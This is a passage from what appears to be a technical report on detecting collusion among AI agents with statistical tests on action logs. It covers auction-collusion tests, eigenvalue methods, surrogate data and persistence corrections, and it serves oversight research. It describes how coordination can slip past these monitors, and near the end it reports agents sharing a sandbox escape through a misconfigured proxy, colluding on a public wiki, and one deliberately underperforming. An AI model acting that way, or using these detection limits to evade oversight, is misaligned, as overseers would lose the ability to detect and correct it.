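Economists who study auctions have long had to separate collusion from common circumstances. If the price of asphalt rises, all road builders will bid more, whether or not they have agreed to. Bajari and Ye (2003), in *Deciding Between Competition and Collusion*, model firms that bid for a contract, each knowing only its own cost. Some causes of those costs are public, such as a firm's distance from the site. They prove that competitive bids must satisfy five conditions, two of which make practical tests:

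- conditional independence: once the public information about costs is taken into account, the firms' bids are independent;
- exchangeability: only costs matter, so if two firms swapped costs, they would also swap bids, and no firm would treat one rival differently from another with the same costs.

They applied both to 450 bids in 138 auctions for seal coating, a type of road maintenance, in Minnesota and the Dakotas. First they regressed each bid, divided by an engineer's estimate of the cost, on the firm's distance from the site, its spare capacity, its experience in the state, and the distance and capacity of its rivals. For each pair of firms they then computed the correlation r between the residuals in the n auctions where both had bid, and tested it with

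½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)) × √(n − 3)

which is approximately standard normal if the true correlation is zero. This is the residual test from the start of the section, applied to one pair at a time.

Four of the 23 pairs of firms failed at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce about one. In three of those pairs, the firms had rarely bid against each other. The fourth pair, firms 2 and 4, had met 67 times, and their residuals had a correlation of −0.52. A negative correlation would be expected if the firms took turns submitting a deliberately high bid. Firms 2 and 5, whose owners had been punished for rigging bids together in the 1980s, failed the exchangeability test.

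Even so, Bajari and Ye concluded that these firms were probably competing. They asked two industry experts what profit margins were plausible, then calculated the margins that each explanation implied. Collusion would have required margins far higher than the experts thought plausible, so they calculated a probability close to 1 for the competitive model.

False alarms are a serious risk with these tests. In an early version of their analysis, Bajari and Ye left out firms' experience in each state, and many pairs of firms failed. Contractors who heard about the pattern immediately suggested the missing variable. Bajari and Ye also point out that two firms that use the same subcontractor's quote will have correlated residuals if the quote is missing from the data. Two AI agents that call the same pricing tool would create the same problem.

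A careful cartel can pass both tests. Each member could work out its competitive bid and then submit 1.1 times that amount. All bids would be 10% too high, but they would relate to costs and to one another as competitive bids do. Imhof ran the tests on the Ticino cartel, where every pair was known to be colluding. At the 5% level, 89% of pairs passed the test of conditional independence and 68% passed the test of exchangeability. The cartel's bids may have looked competitive because it allocated contracts largely by spare capacity and location, which also determine costs.

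When Imhof kept only the contracts that one of the two firms had won, 69% of pairs failed the conditional independence test. That figure may overstate how well the test detects collusion, because selecting contracts where one of the two bids was the lowest tends to create a negative correlation even between honest bidders. It needs to be compared with the figure for competitive auctions. Imhof reports that simple statistics of the bid distribution, which need much less data, produced significantly fewer false negatives in this case.

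Exchangeability tests could be useful for bidding agents because they compare how an agent treats different rivals. Suppose an agent bids lower whenever an outsider has a cheap supplier nearby, but not when a suspected partner does. A common feed would not easily explain the difference. But the test needs inputs that differ between agents and change over time. Bajari and Ye prove that without observable variation in costs, competitive bids are indistinguishable from those of a cartel of only some of the firms.

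### Which agent acted first

If one agent influences another, the second agent's response should come after the first agent's action. A time-lagged correlation matrix captures this order because its entry for agents i and j is the correlation between i's action in one time bin and j's action in an earlier one. The entry for i and j can therefore differ from the entry for j and i, so the eigenvalues can be complex numbers. Biely and Thurner showed that for independent series the eigenvalues fill a disc around zero when there are more bins than series. With 200 agents and 800 bins, the disc's radius is a little under 0.6.

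For 400 stocks and 44,720 five-minute bins, the disc has a radius of about 0.1, but the largest eigenvalue was 4.6. It mainly reflected technology companies, such as Intel and Microsoft, whose returns tended to precede those of many other stocks. The pattern was fairly stable, since the largest eigenvalue lay well outside the disc in each of 11 successive periods of 4,000 bins.

Eigenvalues can miss influence that runs only one way. Suppose 20 agents each copy a leader one bin later, with a lagged correlation of 0.45, and the leader's own actions are unrelated from one bin to the next. The true lagged matrix then has non-zero entries only in the leader's column and off the diagonal, so all its eigenvalues are zero. The overseer should instead use singular values, which measure how strongly combinations of earlier actions predict combinations of later ones. The largest singular value in this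 example is 2.0, compared with about 1.1 for independent agents in an 800-bin log.

However, a slower response to the same input looks just like influence. If 100 agents read a news feed continuously and another 100 check it every 15 minutes, the slow agents repeat the fast agents' actions one time bin later, although neither group can see the other. According to Biely and Thurner, economists mostly attribute lags between stocks to some prices adjusting to new information faster than others. One proposed reason for the difference is that more analysts follow some companies.

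Regressing the agents' actions on past as well as current inputs helps if the overseer has logged them. The order of events is more useful for ruling out explanations. If the supposed follower regularly acts before the supposed leader, it can't be copying the leader's actions. But agents that agreed on a plan in advance can act at the same moment.

### Shuffling agents and shifting time

Surrogate data can show which features of a log a pattern depends on. The most relevant experiment is a guessing game in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025). Ten agents each choose a number from 0 to 50, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate, don't know how many others there are, and learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all respond to this feedback in the same way, the total swings above and below the target,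 so they do better by taking different roles.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. One had plain instructions, a second gave each agent a persona, and a third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. He recorded how far each guess was from an equal share of the target. One of his measures was

I(V now; V next) − the sum over agents of I(X now; V next)

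where V is the group's total error, X is one agent's deviation from an equal share, and I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A positive value means that the total error predicts its own next value better than the agents' separate contributions add up to. Another measure looked for information about a pair's next guesses that only their current guesses together could provide.

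Riedl compared these measures with their values on two kinds of shuffled data. A row shuffle reassigns the guesses within each round to random agents, which keeps the round's total but destroys any lasting roles. A column shuffle disturbs the order of rounds, and Riedl describes it in two ways. In the main text, he shifts the agents' series in time, which keeps each agent's own pattern but breaks the alignment between agents. In the appendix, he moves blocks of two rounds for all agents together. The difference matters for an eigenvalue test because moving all the agents together leaves the ordinary correlation matrix unchanged, so that version can only test for patterns across time.

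On the pair measure, about 32% of groups differed significantly from the shuffled data: 37% with plain instructions, 44% with personas and 18% with the added instruction. On the first measure, only 3.5% of groups were significant at the 5% level, which is fewer than expected by chance, but a test that combined all the groups was highly significant. The conditions differed most clearly in how well three agents' guesses together predicted the group's next error. This predictive information was near zero with plain instructions and with personas, but clearly positive with the added instruction, where agents also showed the most distinct individual habits. Success rates did not differ significantly between conditions.

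Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, present these results as confirming emergence, by which they mean that the agents jointly carry information that none of them carries alone. Emergence in this sense does not require direct contact between agents. Every agent received the same feedback, which depended on everyone's guesses, so it was both a shared input and a channel of influence, like the price in the regression example.

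To see what each shuffle can establish about an action log, suppose the agents follow a shared feed f, so that agent i's action in bin t is √ρ·f(t) plus its own noise. Shifting agent i by a bins and agent j by b bins changes their correlation from ρ to

ρ × (the correlation of f(t − a) with f(t − b)).

This is close to zero if the shifts differ by more than the feed's memory, so shifting removes the effect of the shared input, just as it would remove the effect of influence. The table gives approximate largest eigenvalues for the 800-bin log.

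| Cause of the correlation | Original log | Each agent shifted separately | Row shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed read by all 200 agents, correlation 0.05 | 11.2 | 2.2 | 11.2 |
| All 200 respond to their average, correlation 0.05 | 11.2 | 2.2 | 11.2 |
| Feed read by 20 agents, correlation 0.3 | 7.0 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Ring of 20, correlation 0.3 | 7.0 | 2.2 | 2.3 |

Rejecting the null hypothesis based on time-shifted data shows only that the agents are synchronised. The row shuffle also helps distinguish a pattern that involves all the agents from one that involves particular agents. Neither test can distinguish agents responding to a shared feed from agents influencing one another.

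A better surrogate keeps the response to the shared input. The overseer sorts the bins into groups with similar inputs, such as the same hour and a similar amount of news, and shuffles each agent's actions only within a group. This resembles Kohli's shuffling of errors among questions of similar difficulty. Ten equal groups preserve about 96% of the variation in a normally distributed input. The method copes with non-linear responses, but it still requires the overseer to have logged the right inputs. (Behaviour that drifts over the length of the log needs further precautions.)

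### Changing what the agents see

An experiment can provide information that a passive log lacks. A platform that supplies the news feed can deliver the news one bin late to a randomly chosen half of the agents. If the feed alone causes the correlation of 0.05, and news in successive bins is unrelated, the same-bin correlation between the two halves falls to zero. The common mode then splits into two, each with an eigenvalue of about 6. If the agents are responding to one another instead, the two halves will still be correlated within the same bin. The average correlation between the halves would vary by only about 0.002 by chance in 800 bins, so the test can detect even a weak correlation. The test fails if the late agents can get the news elsewhere.

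The overseer can also give one agent random private nudges, for example prompts that make it slightly more or less active in each bin. If another agent's actions correlate with the nudges, and the nudges reached only the first agent, the effect must have passed through that agent. With 199 other agents to check in an 800-bin log, a correlation of about 0.13 is significant. This test would not detect agents that agreed on a plan earlier and no longer react to one another.

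Closing a suspected channel, such as a message board, tests that channel directly. The overseer should close it at random times, so that the shutdowns don't coincide with quiet nights or market closures. A plan already in the agents' memories may survive the shutdown, and the agents may find another channel.

The most informative experiment is to run an isolated copy of each agent on the same inputs. The copies share the originals' models, prompts and feeds but have no contact with one another, so they show how much synchrony there would be anyway. To compare the two logs, the overseer multiplies the inverse of the isolated covariance matrix by the live one and computes the eigenvalues of the result. If contact makes no difference, these eigenvalues average somewhat above 1 and, for large matrices, lie between

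[(1 − √(c + y − cy)) / (1 − y)]² and [(1 + √(c + y − cy)) / (1 − y)]²

where c is N divided by the number of live bins and y is N divided by the number of isolated bins. The isolated log must have more bins than there are agents. These limits are the same however strongly a shared feed correlates the agents, because its effect appears in both matrices and cancels.

Let ℓ now be the largest factor by which contact multiplies the variance of any combination of agents. An upper outlier appears if

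ℓ > (1 + √(c + y − cy)) / (1 − y).

The table gives this threshold for 200 agents. It also gives the correlation that contact would have to create within a group of 20 otherwise uncorrelated agents to reach the threshold.

| Live bins | Isolated bins | Upper edge | Threshold for ℓ | Correlation needed in a group of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 400 | 13.9 | 3.73 | 0.14 |
| 800 | 800 | 4.9 | 2.22 | 0.06 |
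| 800 | 3,200 | 2.7 | 1.65 | 0.03 |
| 800 | unlimited | 2.25 | 1.50 | 0.03 |

The first row could also describe an 800-bin log in which a channel was closed half the time. Comparing two noisy matrices is much harder than comparing one with a known standard, so it helps to run the isolated copies for longer than the originals. For a ring with a correlation of 0.1, the outlier lies near 5.3, not far above the edge, when both logs have 800 bins. When the copies run for 3,200 bins, it lies near 3.6, well above the edge at 2.7.

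If the copies receive exactly the same inputs in the same bins, the overseer can subtract each copy's actions from those of its original. This cancels the shared response, even if the response is non-linear or the overseer doesn't know which inputs caused it. The overseer can then apply the ordinary eigenvalue test to the differences, with its edge at 2.25. Each copy adds its own randomness, which halves the ring's correlation from 0.1 to 0.05 and puts the ring's outlier near 2.5. Averaging four copies of each agent raises the outlier to about 2.9.

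Prices complicate this comparison too. If the copies see the prices recorded in the live run, they will react to any signals the ring sent through those prices, and the overseer will count those reactions as innocent and detect only contact by other routes. If the copies trade in a separate simulated market, the overseer has to make that market realistic. The copies should also start from a time before the suspected contact, or their memories may already contain the ring's plan.

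A clear difference between the live and isolated logs shows that contact changed what the agents did, though the contact may still be legitimate. The absence of a difference does not rule out coordination. Copies of the same model could each reason that the others will keep prices high, and keep their own prices high without any contact. The isolated copies would then behave the same way as the live ones.

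The available methods depend on who is investigating. An operator has the models, prompts and memories, so it can copy its agents, nudge them and replay their inputs. A marketplace that hosts other people's agents usually can't copy them, but it can delay its own feeds and close its own message boards. A regulator usually has neither the agents nor control over what they see. With only an action log, it can subtract the common mode, split the inverse matrix, look at time lags and shuffle the data. If it can also obtain the inputs or costs, it can use the regression and bidding tests. It might also use accidental experiments, such as an outage that cuts off a news feed for only some agents. To compare the agents with isolated copies, it would normally have to require the operator to run the comparison, and if the agents belong to several operators, all of them would have to cooperate.

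## Short and non-stationary logs

The critical value of 2.27 assumes that each time bin is an independent draw from the same distribution. But agents' behaviour persists from one bin to the next, and their workloads, models and instructions change from day to day. These violations can produce outliers among unrelated agents or hide a coordinated group.

### Persistence

The simplest model of persistence is a first-order autoregression, in which an agent's activity in each bin equals φ times its activity in the previous bin plus fresh noise. With φ = 0.9 and fifteen-minute bins, the effect of a busy spell halves in about 100 minutes.

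If two independent agents both persist, they will sometimes be busy during the same few hours by chance, and many bins in a row will then agree. The variance of their measured correlation rises from 1/T to (1/T) × (1 + φ²)/(1 − φ²). At φ = 0.9 this is 9.5 times as large, as if the log had 84 bins instead of 800, and the typical chance correlation goes from 0.035 to 0.11. (If only one of the two persists, nothing changes.)

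Yao (2011), in *A note on a Marčenko-Pastur type theorem for time series*, worked out what this does to the eigenvalues when all the series are independent and equally persistent. One can split a steady series into waves of different frequencies, which are nearly independent of one another even though the bins are not. Let f be the variance at each frequency, scaled so that it averages 1. The upper edge of the bulk is then the smallest value of

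1/u + the average over frequencies of 1/(1/f − qu)

for positive u small enough to keep every denominator positive. Without persistence, f is 1 at every frequency and the minimum is the familiar (1 + √q)². In an autoregression with φ = 0.9, f ranges from 0.05 for the fastest waves to 19 for the slowest, so a few slow waves carry most of the variance. The average has a closed form, which makes the edge the minimum over u of

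1/u + (1 − φ²) / √((1 + φ² − qu(1 − φ²))² − 4φ²).

The detection threshold also changes. If A(u) denotes the second term, then by the same argument as for independent bins, a group with true eigenvalue ℓ produces an outlier at ℓA(u), where u solves ℓ = 1 + 1/(uA(u)), as long as this u is smaller than the one that gives the edge. This assumes that the group's common series is as persistent as the rest of the data. The table applies both formulas to 200 agents and 800 bins.

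| φ | Equivalent bins for one pair | Upper edge | Threshold for ℓ | Correlation needed in a group of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 2.25 | 1.50 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 480 | 2.89 | 1.77 | 0.04 |
| 0.7 | 274 | 3.87 | 2.13 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 84 | 8.15 | 3.4 | 0.13 |
| 0.95 | 41 | 14.0 | 4.8 | 0.20 |

At φ = 0.9, an overseer who still used 2.27 as the cutoff would flag many eigenvalues that are only noise. The ring of 20 agents with a correlation of 0.1, which had an outlier at 3.3 in the original example, now falls below the threshold and no longer produces an eigenvalue outside the bulk. The stronger ring, with a correlation of 0.3, still produces an outlier at about 10.

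Putting the equivalent number of bins into the ordinary formula gives too low an edge. With 84 bins the result is 6.5, well short of 8.15. The lower Q that Barthélemy and colleagues fitted to the Renater traffic may have the same problem.

Real agents will also differ in how persistent they are, and few will follow a first-order autoregression exactly. *A Random Matrix Approach to VARMA Processes* (Burda, Jarosz and colleagues, 2010) derives the spectrum for a wider family of models, in which past noise can also have a delayed effect, and its explicit solution matched simulations. For a mixed population of agents, simulating the spectrum is probably easier than deriving it.

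### Drift

As φ approaches 1, an agent's activity wanders instead of returning to a normal level. In the extreme case, a random walk, each bin adds an independent step to the last value. Onatski and Wang (2021), in *Spurious Factor Analysis*, showed that a few eigenvectors account for nearly all the variance of many independent random walks. The first accounts for 61%, the second for 15% and the third for 7%.

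These percentages come from writing a random walk, after subtracting its average, as a sum of cosine waves that complete half a cycle over the log, then a full cycle, then one and a half, and so on. The size of the k-th wave is random, with a variance proportional to 1/k². Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, the k-th wave accounts for 6/(kπ)² of the total variance. Every walk contains the same waves in different random amounts, so agents that drift independently look as if they were responding to a few common influences.

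Because the amounts are as likely to be negative as positive, the first eigenvector will have about equal numbers of positive and negative weights, which an overseer might mistake for two opposing camps. Plotting the eigenvector's combined series over time helps, because a smooth half-cosine suggests drift. But Onatski and Wang (2024) warn in *Spurious Factors in Data with Local-to-Unit Roots* that other kinds of slow movement produce other shapes, so the absence of a cosine is only weak evidence against drift.

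The percentages above are for covariance matrices. Standardising the series reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. Hamilton, Ma and Xi (2022), in *Principal Component Analysis for a Mix of Stationary and Nonstationary Variables*, simulated 100 unrelated series, half random walks and half plain noise, and standardised them all. With 100 observations, three components explained 38% of the variance. With 1,000 observations they still explained 37%, because the random walks also drift further over a longer log.

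Series that drift but eventually return to their mean cause a similar problem. When Hamilton and colleagues replaced the random walks with autoregressions at φ = 0.99, the first component explained 43% of the variance with 100 observations and 36% with 1,000. Onatski and Wang's later paper extends their theory to such cases. In one example, the first eigenvector explains 38% of the variance. For an 800-bin log, that example would correspond to values of φ between 0.988 and 1.

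In a short log, even φ = 0.9 is enough to produce large leading components from independent series. In Gonzalo and Pitarakis (2020), *Spurious Relationships in High Dimensional Systems with Strong or Mild Persistence*, the first two components of 50 independent series with this persistence explained 22% and 16% of the variance over 100 bins, compared with 5.6% and 5.1% for series without persistence. Over 500 bins, the two together fell to 15.5%, so a longer log does help when persistence is this mild.

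Onatski and Wang also consider series that switch between 0 and 1 at random times, which is close to a log of agents whose owners turn them on and off. If each agent switches once per log on average, Onatski and Wang's formulas imply that the first eigenvector explains about 45% of the variance, even though the agents are independent. Cutting the log into narrower bins makes no difference, because it only records the same few switches in more detail.

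They recount how the economist Uhlig, discussing a study of 245 economic series, generated independent artificial series with similar persistence and extracted "factors" from them. These factors explained a share of variance so close to that in the real data that he first suspected an error in his code. An overseer can run the same check on a log by fitting a φ to each agent and simulating 200 independent agents with those values.

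The relative sizes of the largest eigenvalues can also help distinguish drift from a real common influence. For random walks, the largest eigenvalues of the covariance matrix fall off as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, whereas a real common influence usually leaves a sudden gap after the last outlier. He and Zhang (2023), in *Detecting Spurious Factor Models*, based a test on this difference. They subtract the logarithm of the (k+1)th eigenvalue from the average logarithm of the k largest, which for random walks gives 1.39, 1.50 and 1.58 for k = 1, 2 and 3. In a preliminary version of the paper, the test could not rule out drift as the explanation for employment data from 58 US sectors, where a single component accounts for about 90% of the variance.

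### Daily cycles, updates and changes of regime

Most agents' activity follows the working day of the people they serve. Suppose a daily cycle accounts for 5% of each agent's variance. If all 200 agents keep the same hours, every pair has a correlation of 0.05 and the largest true eigenvalue is 10.95, as with the news feed. If the people they serve live all around the world, the average correlation is zero, but the cycle still produces two eigenvalues of about 6. One contrasts agents that are busiest at noon with those busiest at midnight, and the other contrasts those busiest at 6 a.m. with those busiest at 6 p.m.

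The overseer can subtract each agent's average for each time of day. This requires estimating 96 averages per agent from little more than eight days of data, which leaves the equivalent of 704 bins and raises the edge to 2.35. The subtraction also removes any coordination that happens at the same time every day, such as a ring that always trades at the close.

A model update can make uncoordinated agents look like a ring. Suppose a provider updates the model behind 60 of the agents halfway through the log, and each of them becomes more active by half a standard deviation. That step adds 0.0625 to a variance of 1, so any two of the 60 have a correlation of 0.0625/1.0625, or 0.059, and the group has a true eigenvalue of 4.5. The updates need not be simultaneous. If one agent updates 40% of the way through the log and another 60%, their steps still have a correlation of 2/3. An overseer who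 knows the update times can subtract each agent's average separately before and after its update, which requires only one extra average per agent.

Sometimes the correlations themselves change, as when a ring coordinates for one day and then stops. If 20 agents have a correlation of 0.3 during 100 of the 800 bins and none in the rest, their average correlation is 0.0375 and their true eigenvalue is 1.7. The outlier would lie near 2.31, barely above the critical value. If the overseer analysed only those 100 bins, the outlier would lie near 9.1, against a critical value of 5.9. But the overseer would have to know which 100 bins to examine, or test many different windows.

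### Rare events and bursts

Many agents do very little in most bins. An agent that acts once in 800 bins has a standardised series of about −0.04 in every bin except one, where it is 28. Two such agents that happen to act in the same bin have identical series and a correlation of exactly 1.

If each of the 200 agents acts once, at a random time, about 25 pairs will share a bin. In roughly four logs out of five, at least three agents will act in the same bin and produce an eigenvalue of at least 3, well above the edge of 2.27. One-minute bins increase the number of bins to 12,000 and lower the edge to 1.27, but there is still about an 80% chance that two agents share a minute and produce an eigenvalue of 2. The rule for minimum log length is based on the number of bins, but the information here comes from the 200 events, so finer bins don't add any.

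Shuffling each agent's bins gives a valid critical value here too, but the test is less sensitive. With fifteen-minute bins, four agents share a bin by chance in about 10% of logs and five in about 0.5%, so the overseer could flag only groups of five or more.

Heavy tails cause a milder version of the same problem. Suppose a service comes back after an outage, and ten agents that were waiting for it all act at 20 standard deviations above their usual level in the same bin. That one bin gives each pair a correlation of 0.33, and the ten agents have a true eigenvalue of 4. The overseer could replace each agent's counts with their ranks, so that the busiest bin is ranked 800th of 800 however extreme it was. A single bin can then contribute no more than about 0.004 to any correlation. But ranking would also hide a group that colludes in one large joint action. It is probably better to run the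 test on both the raw counts and the ranks, and to look at the bins responsible if the results differ.

### Agents that join or leave

The calculations so far assume that all 200 agents are present throughout the log. If an overseer fills in zeros for an agent's missing bins, its arrival looks like a jump in activity. If ten agents start work halfway through the log and then act independently, each with an average of four actions per bin and a variance of four, the jump accounts for two thirds of each agent's total variance. Any two of them therefore have a correlation of 0.67, and together the ten produce an eigenvalue of 7.

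Keeping only the bins in which every agent was present avoids this, but a single late arrival can then mean discarding half the log. Another option is to calculate each correlation from the bins that the two agents share. The resulting matrix can have negative eigenvalues, which cannot be variances, and its noise differs from pair to pair, so the usual edge does not apply.

A third method is to standardise each agent over its own time in the log and fill the gaps with zero, which is the agent's average after standardising. This gives a valid correlation matrix but weakens the correlations. If one agent was present for the first three quarters of the log and another for the last three quarters, they overlap for half of it, and their measured correlation shrinks to two thirds of its true value.

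### Differencing and forecast errors

Economists usually remove drift by differencing, which means analysing the change from each bin to the next instead of the level. A random walk's changes are independent, so differencing removes the spurious factors. Onatski and Wang recommend comparing the results from levels with those from differences, and Gonzalo and Pitarakis argue for differencing even when the series are only mildly persistent.

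Differencing works well for agents with φ = 0.9. Their changes are almost independent from bin to bin, so the edge returns to about 2.27 and the ring with a correlation of 0.1 is visible again near 3.3. For agents without persistence, differencing does some harm, because a high value in one bin produces an upward change followed by a downward one. By Yao's formula, this moves the edge in the running example from 2.25 to 2.65 and the threshold from 1.5 to 1.65. In Gonzalo and Pitarakis's simulation, differencing plain noise raised the first component's share from 5.6% to 6.8%.

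Differencing can weaken the signal more when a group coordinates slowly. Suppose 20 agents share a persistent common series (φ = 0.9) that accounts for 10% of each one's variance, and the rest is noise that changes from bin to bin. The common series moves much less between bins than the noise does, so differencing reduces the correlation between agents from 0.1 to 0.011. The group's true eigenvalue drops from 2.9 to 1.2, below the detection threshold.

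A gentler alternative is prewhitening, in which the overseer regresses each agent's activity on its own recent past and runs the eigenvalue test on the forecast errors. The regression adapts to each agent, so it roughly differences a random walk but leaves plain noise unchanged. In the example of slow coordination, a good forecasting model would leave a correlation of about 0.06, which is enough to produce an outlier.

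Hamilton and colleagues propose using forecast errors for economic data because the analyst then doesn't have to decide which series are drifting. In their simulation with 100 observations, using one-step-ahead forecast errors cut the first component's share of the variance from 23% to 4.1%, close to the 4% predicted by the Marchenko-Pastur edge. A standard criterion for counting factors then gave the correct count, zero, in every sample.

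They prefer longer forecasts when there is enough data, because one-step errors are sensitive to extreme values. A 24-step error is the sum of 24 separate shocks, so the extremes tend to average out. In one example with heavy tails, the chance of an error beyond four standard deviations was 1.4% at one step and 0.005% at 24. But consecutive 24-step errors share most of their shocks, which makes the errors persistent again, and the method needed at least 600 observations to be reliable. For an 800-bin log, one-step errors with some limit on extreme values are probably the better choice.

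### Sign flips and circular shifts

An overseer can build a null distribution that includes the agents' habits instead of cleaning them out of the data. Ordinary shuffling loses the timing, including the busy and quiet hours that affect all the agents.

*Selecting the number of components in PCA via random signflips* (Hong, Sheng and Dobriban, 2020) proposes keeping every entry in place and reversing its sign with probability one half. This preserves hours in which every agent's activity varies widely, but makes any agreement in direction between agents random. The paper proves an exact guarantee for independent entries with symmetric distributions. If the overseer makes 19 sign-flipped copies of the log and raises an alarm only when the real log's largest eigenvalue exceeds that of every copy, false alarms occur at most 5% of the time, whatever the size of the matrix.

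Sign flips have a large advantage over shuffling when the noise is uneven. In an example with one real component and noise that varied across the matrix, shuffling found eleven components and sign flips found one. In measurements of light from 5,000 quasars at 1,081 wavelengths, one version of the shuffling test selected 133 components and the matching sign-flip test selected four. Hong and colleagues think selections above 100 are unlikely to be correct for this dataset, though nobody knows the true number.

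Action counts are rarely symmetric around their average, because they can rise far above it but not fall far below it. The method can still work without this symmetry if the matrix is large, but it loses the exact guarantee. Flipping the signs of entries one at a time also destroys persistence, so for agents with φ = 0.9 the critical value would be near 2.3 instead of above 8.

For dependent data, Hong and colleagues flip whole blocks of entries together. In their simulation, only this method stayed accurate at every level of dependence they tried. Prewhitening helped the other methods, but only until the dependence within blocks became strong. An overseer should make each block a stretch of one agent's series, perhaps 40 bins for φ = 0.9. Blocks that include several agents would preserve the coordination that the test is meant to detect.

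Shifting each agent's series in time, as Riedl did, keeps even more of its behaviour. In a circular shift, the end of the series wraps around to the beginning, so the critical value accounts for persistence, bursts and rare events. Shifting by whole days also preserves the daily cycle, and the procedure then tests whether the agents are more synchronised than their daily cycles imply. With only eight days in the log, though, any two agents have a one-in-eight chance of staying aligned, so some real coordination will remain in the null distribution.

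Shifting does not correct for drift. In the covariance matrix of independent random walks, the first eigenvector accounts for 61% of the variance because all the walks share a half-cosine with the same starting point. Random shifts scatter the starting points, and the first two eigenvectors then account for about 30% each. Compared with the shifted logs, the original would look clearly coordinated even though the walks are independent. The overseer therefore has to remove drift before shifting, or analyse periods short enough that drift does not matter.

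### How long a window to use

Analysing a log in shorter windows limits the drift within each window but increases the noise. Gómez Morales describes the same trade-off for stock prices, where correlations from short windows are noisy and those from long windows are too slow to reflect the current state of the market. The usual compromise is a window of 20 or 40 trading days.

For agents, one can work out the trade-off. Suppose that each agent's level of activity takes a small random step in every bin, with a standard deviation of s, measured in units of its ordinary bin-to-bin noise. Within a window of W bins, the half-cosine then acts like a group with a true eigenvalue of

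1 + N × s² × W/π²

and the usual formulas for the threshold and the outlier apply. With s = 0.01, an agent's level typically moves by only 0.28 over the whole 800-bin log, which would be hard to see in a plot. The table compares the false outlier from this drift with the real one from the ring of 20 agents with a correlation of 0.1.

| Window (bins) | 5% critical value | Outlier from drift | Outlier from the ring |
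|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.94 | none | 5.95 |
| 200 | 4.06 | none | 4.43 |
| 400 | 2.95 | 2.93 | 3.66 |
| 800 | 2.27 | 3.03 | 3.28 |
| 1,600 | 1.85 | 4.41 | 3.09 |

With 100 bins, the overseer has an even chance of finding the ring. With 800, the ring is easy to find, but drift produces a false outlier almost as large, and with 1,600 the false outlier is larger. A window of 200 to 400 bins, or two to four days, finds the ring and mostly avoids the drift. If the steps were twice as large, drift would become visible at 145 bins, before the ring is reliably detectable. No window length would then work well, and the overseer would have to use forecast errors.

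Exponential weighting avoids the sharp boundaries of a window by giving each bin slightly less weight than the one after it. If each weight is 0.99 times the next, chance correlations are about as large as in a plain window of 200 bins. However, the eigenvalues spread out further, with the edge at 4.5 instead of 4.0, and the detection threshold rises from 2.0 to 2.3. The ring's outlier lies near 4.7, much closer to the edge than in the plain window. But the estimate responds quickly to new behaviour, and an old burst fades gradually instead of dropping out all at once.

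### Repeated tests

If the overseer tests four separate windows of 200 bins, testing each at 1.25% keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. This raises the critical value from 4.06 to about 4.13 and lowers the chance of finding the ring in a given window from about 95% to a little over 90%. A ring that lasts through all four windows can be detected in any of them.

Sliding the window forward one bin at a time gives 601 windows. If the agents are independent, about 30 of these windows will raise a false alarm on average at the 5% level. The alarms come in runs, because neighbouring windows share 199 of their 200 bins, so dividing 5% by 601 would be far too strict. A better method is to slide the window over each surrogate log, record the largest eigenvalue across all its windows, and set the threshold at the value that only 5% of the surrogate logs exceed.

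Continuous monitoring has no final test, so the overseer has to decide how often a false alarm is tolerable. Testing once every 200 bins gives a false alarm about every six weeks at the 5% level and about every seven months at the 1% level.

The choices described in this section also multiply the number of tests. An overseer who tries five bin widths in four windows runs 20 tests. If these were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level would be 64%. The overseer can avoid this by fixing the bin width, cleaning method and window before looking at the log, or by repeating the entire search on every surrogate log.

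## What logs of deployed agents would allow

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have run the eigenvalue test on the action logs of AI agents. The closest work is *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (2026), which applies a spectral method to agents' hidden states, the numbers a model computes internally before producing an output. As a control, the researchers trained twelve agents so that members of the same group gave the same output for the same input 98.4% of the time, although they never exchanged messages or shared parameters. The researchers recorded the hidden states while giving each agent its own random inputs, because a common input would have been enough to correlate the states. An overseer with only an action log can't assign separate inputs, because the agents have already responded to whatever inputs they shared.

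Two public archives from 2026 record the actions of thousands of deployed agents. One is the edit history of a German wiki that agents used as a message board, and the other comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

### The wiki incident

On September 4, 2026, the Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. The board was DseWiki, which Fortune (2026) describes as a largely dormant German-language programming wiki. Over six weeks, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI models posted about 18,000 messages there under 3,700 self-chosen names, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026).

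According to Murtuza's summary of the investigators' findings, the agents were answering timed research questions over several rounds and used the wiki to pass answers to one another. Their sandbox (a restricted computing environment) should have stopped them from writing to the internet, but they shared a way around it that exploited a badly configured proxy. In at least one case, an agent sacrificed its own performance to help another that had fallen behind. A volunteer moderator noticed the posts on June 2 and spent weeks deleting them by hand, restoring the vandalised front page at least nine times. The investigators don't know whether the task was part of the models' training or an evaluation.

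The posts leave little doubt that the agents worked together in a way their developers did not intend. The wiki is therefore a useful case for checking whether a statistical test would have detected the coordination without anyone reading the posts.

Murtuza analysed 13,692 revisions (saved edits) by 3,102 agents on 4,027 pages. The main test counts how many pairs of revisions made to the same page within 24 hours have different authors. It then shuffles the authors' names among the revisions 2,000 times to estimate the count expected by chance.

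The first version found highly significant coordination, with a p-value of 0.0005. The program had already discarded every pair by a single author, so all 2,286,667 remaining pairs had different authors. Shuffling the names created some same-author pairs, so the real log was bound to look extreme by comparison. The p-value could not reveal the mistake, because 0.0005 is the smallest value that 2,000 shuffles can produce. Murtuza noticed the error because the number of pairs with different authors equalled the total.

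The corrected test used the 606 agents with at least five revisions each. Of their 27,162 pairs, 24,052 (88.6%) had different authors, significantly fewer than expected by chance. Agents tended to make several edits in a row to the same page, and this outweighed any tendency to edit alongside others.

This result is weak evidence against coordination, because the test could hardly have given any other result. If the 606 agents had all edited equally often, two randomly chosen revisions would have had different authors 99.8% of the time. Coordination could have raised that share by at most 0.2 percentage points, while ordinary editing sessions could lower it by much more. Murtuza also warns that the test has limited power with so many agents.

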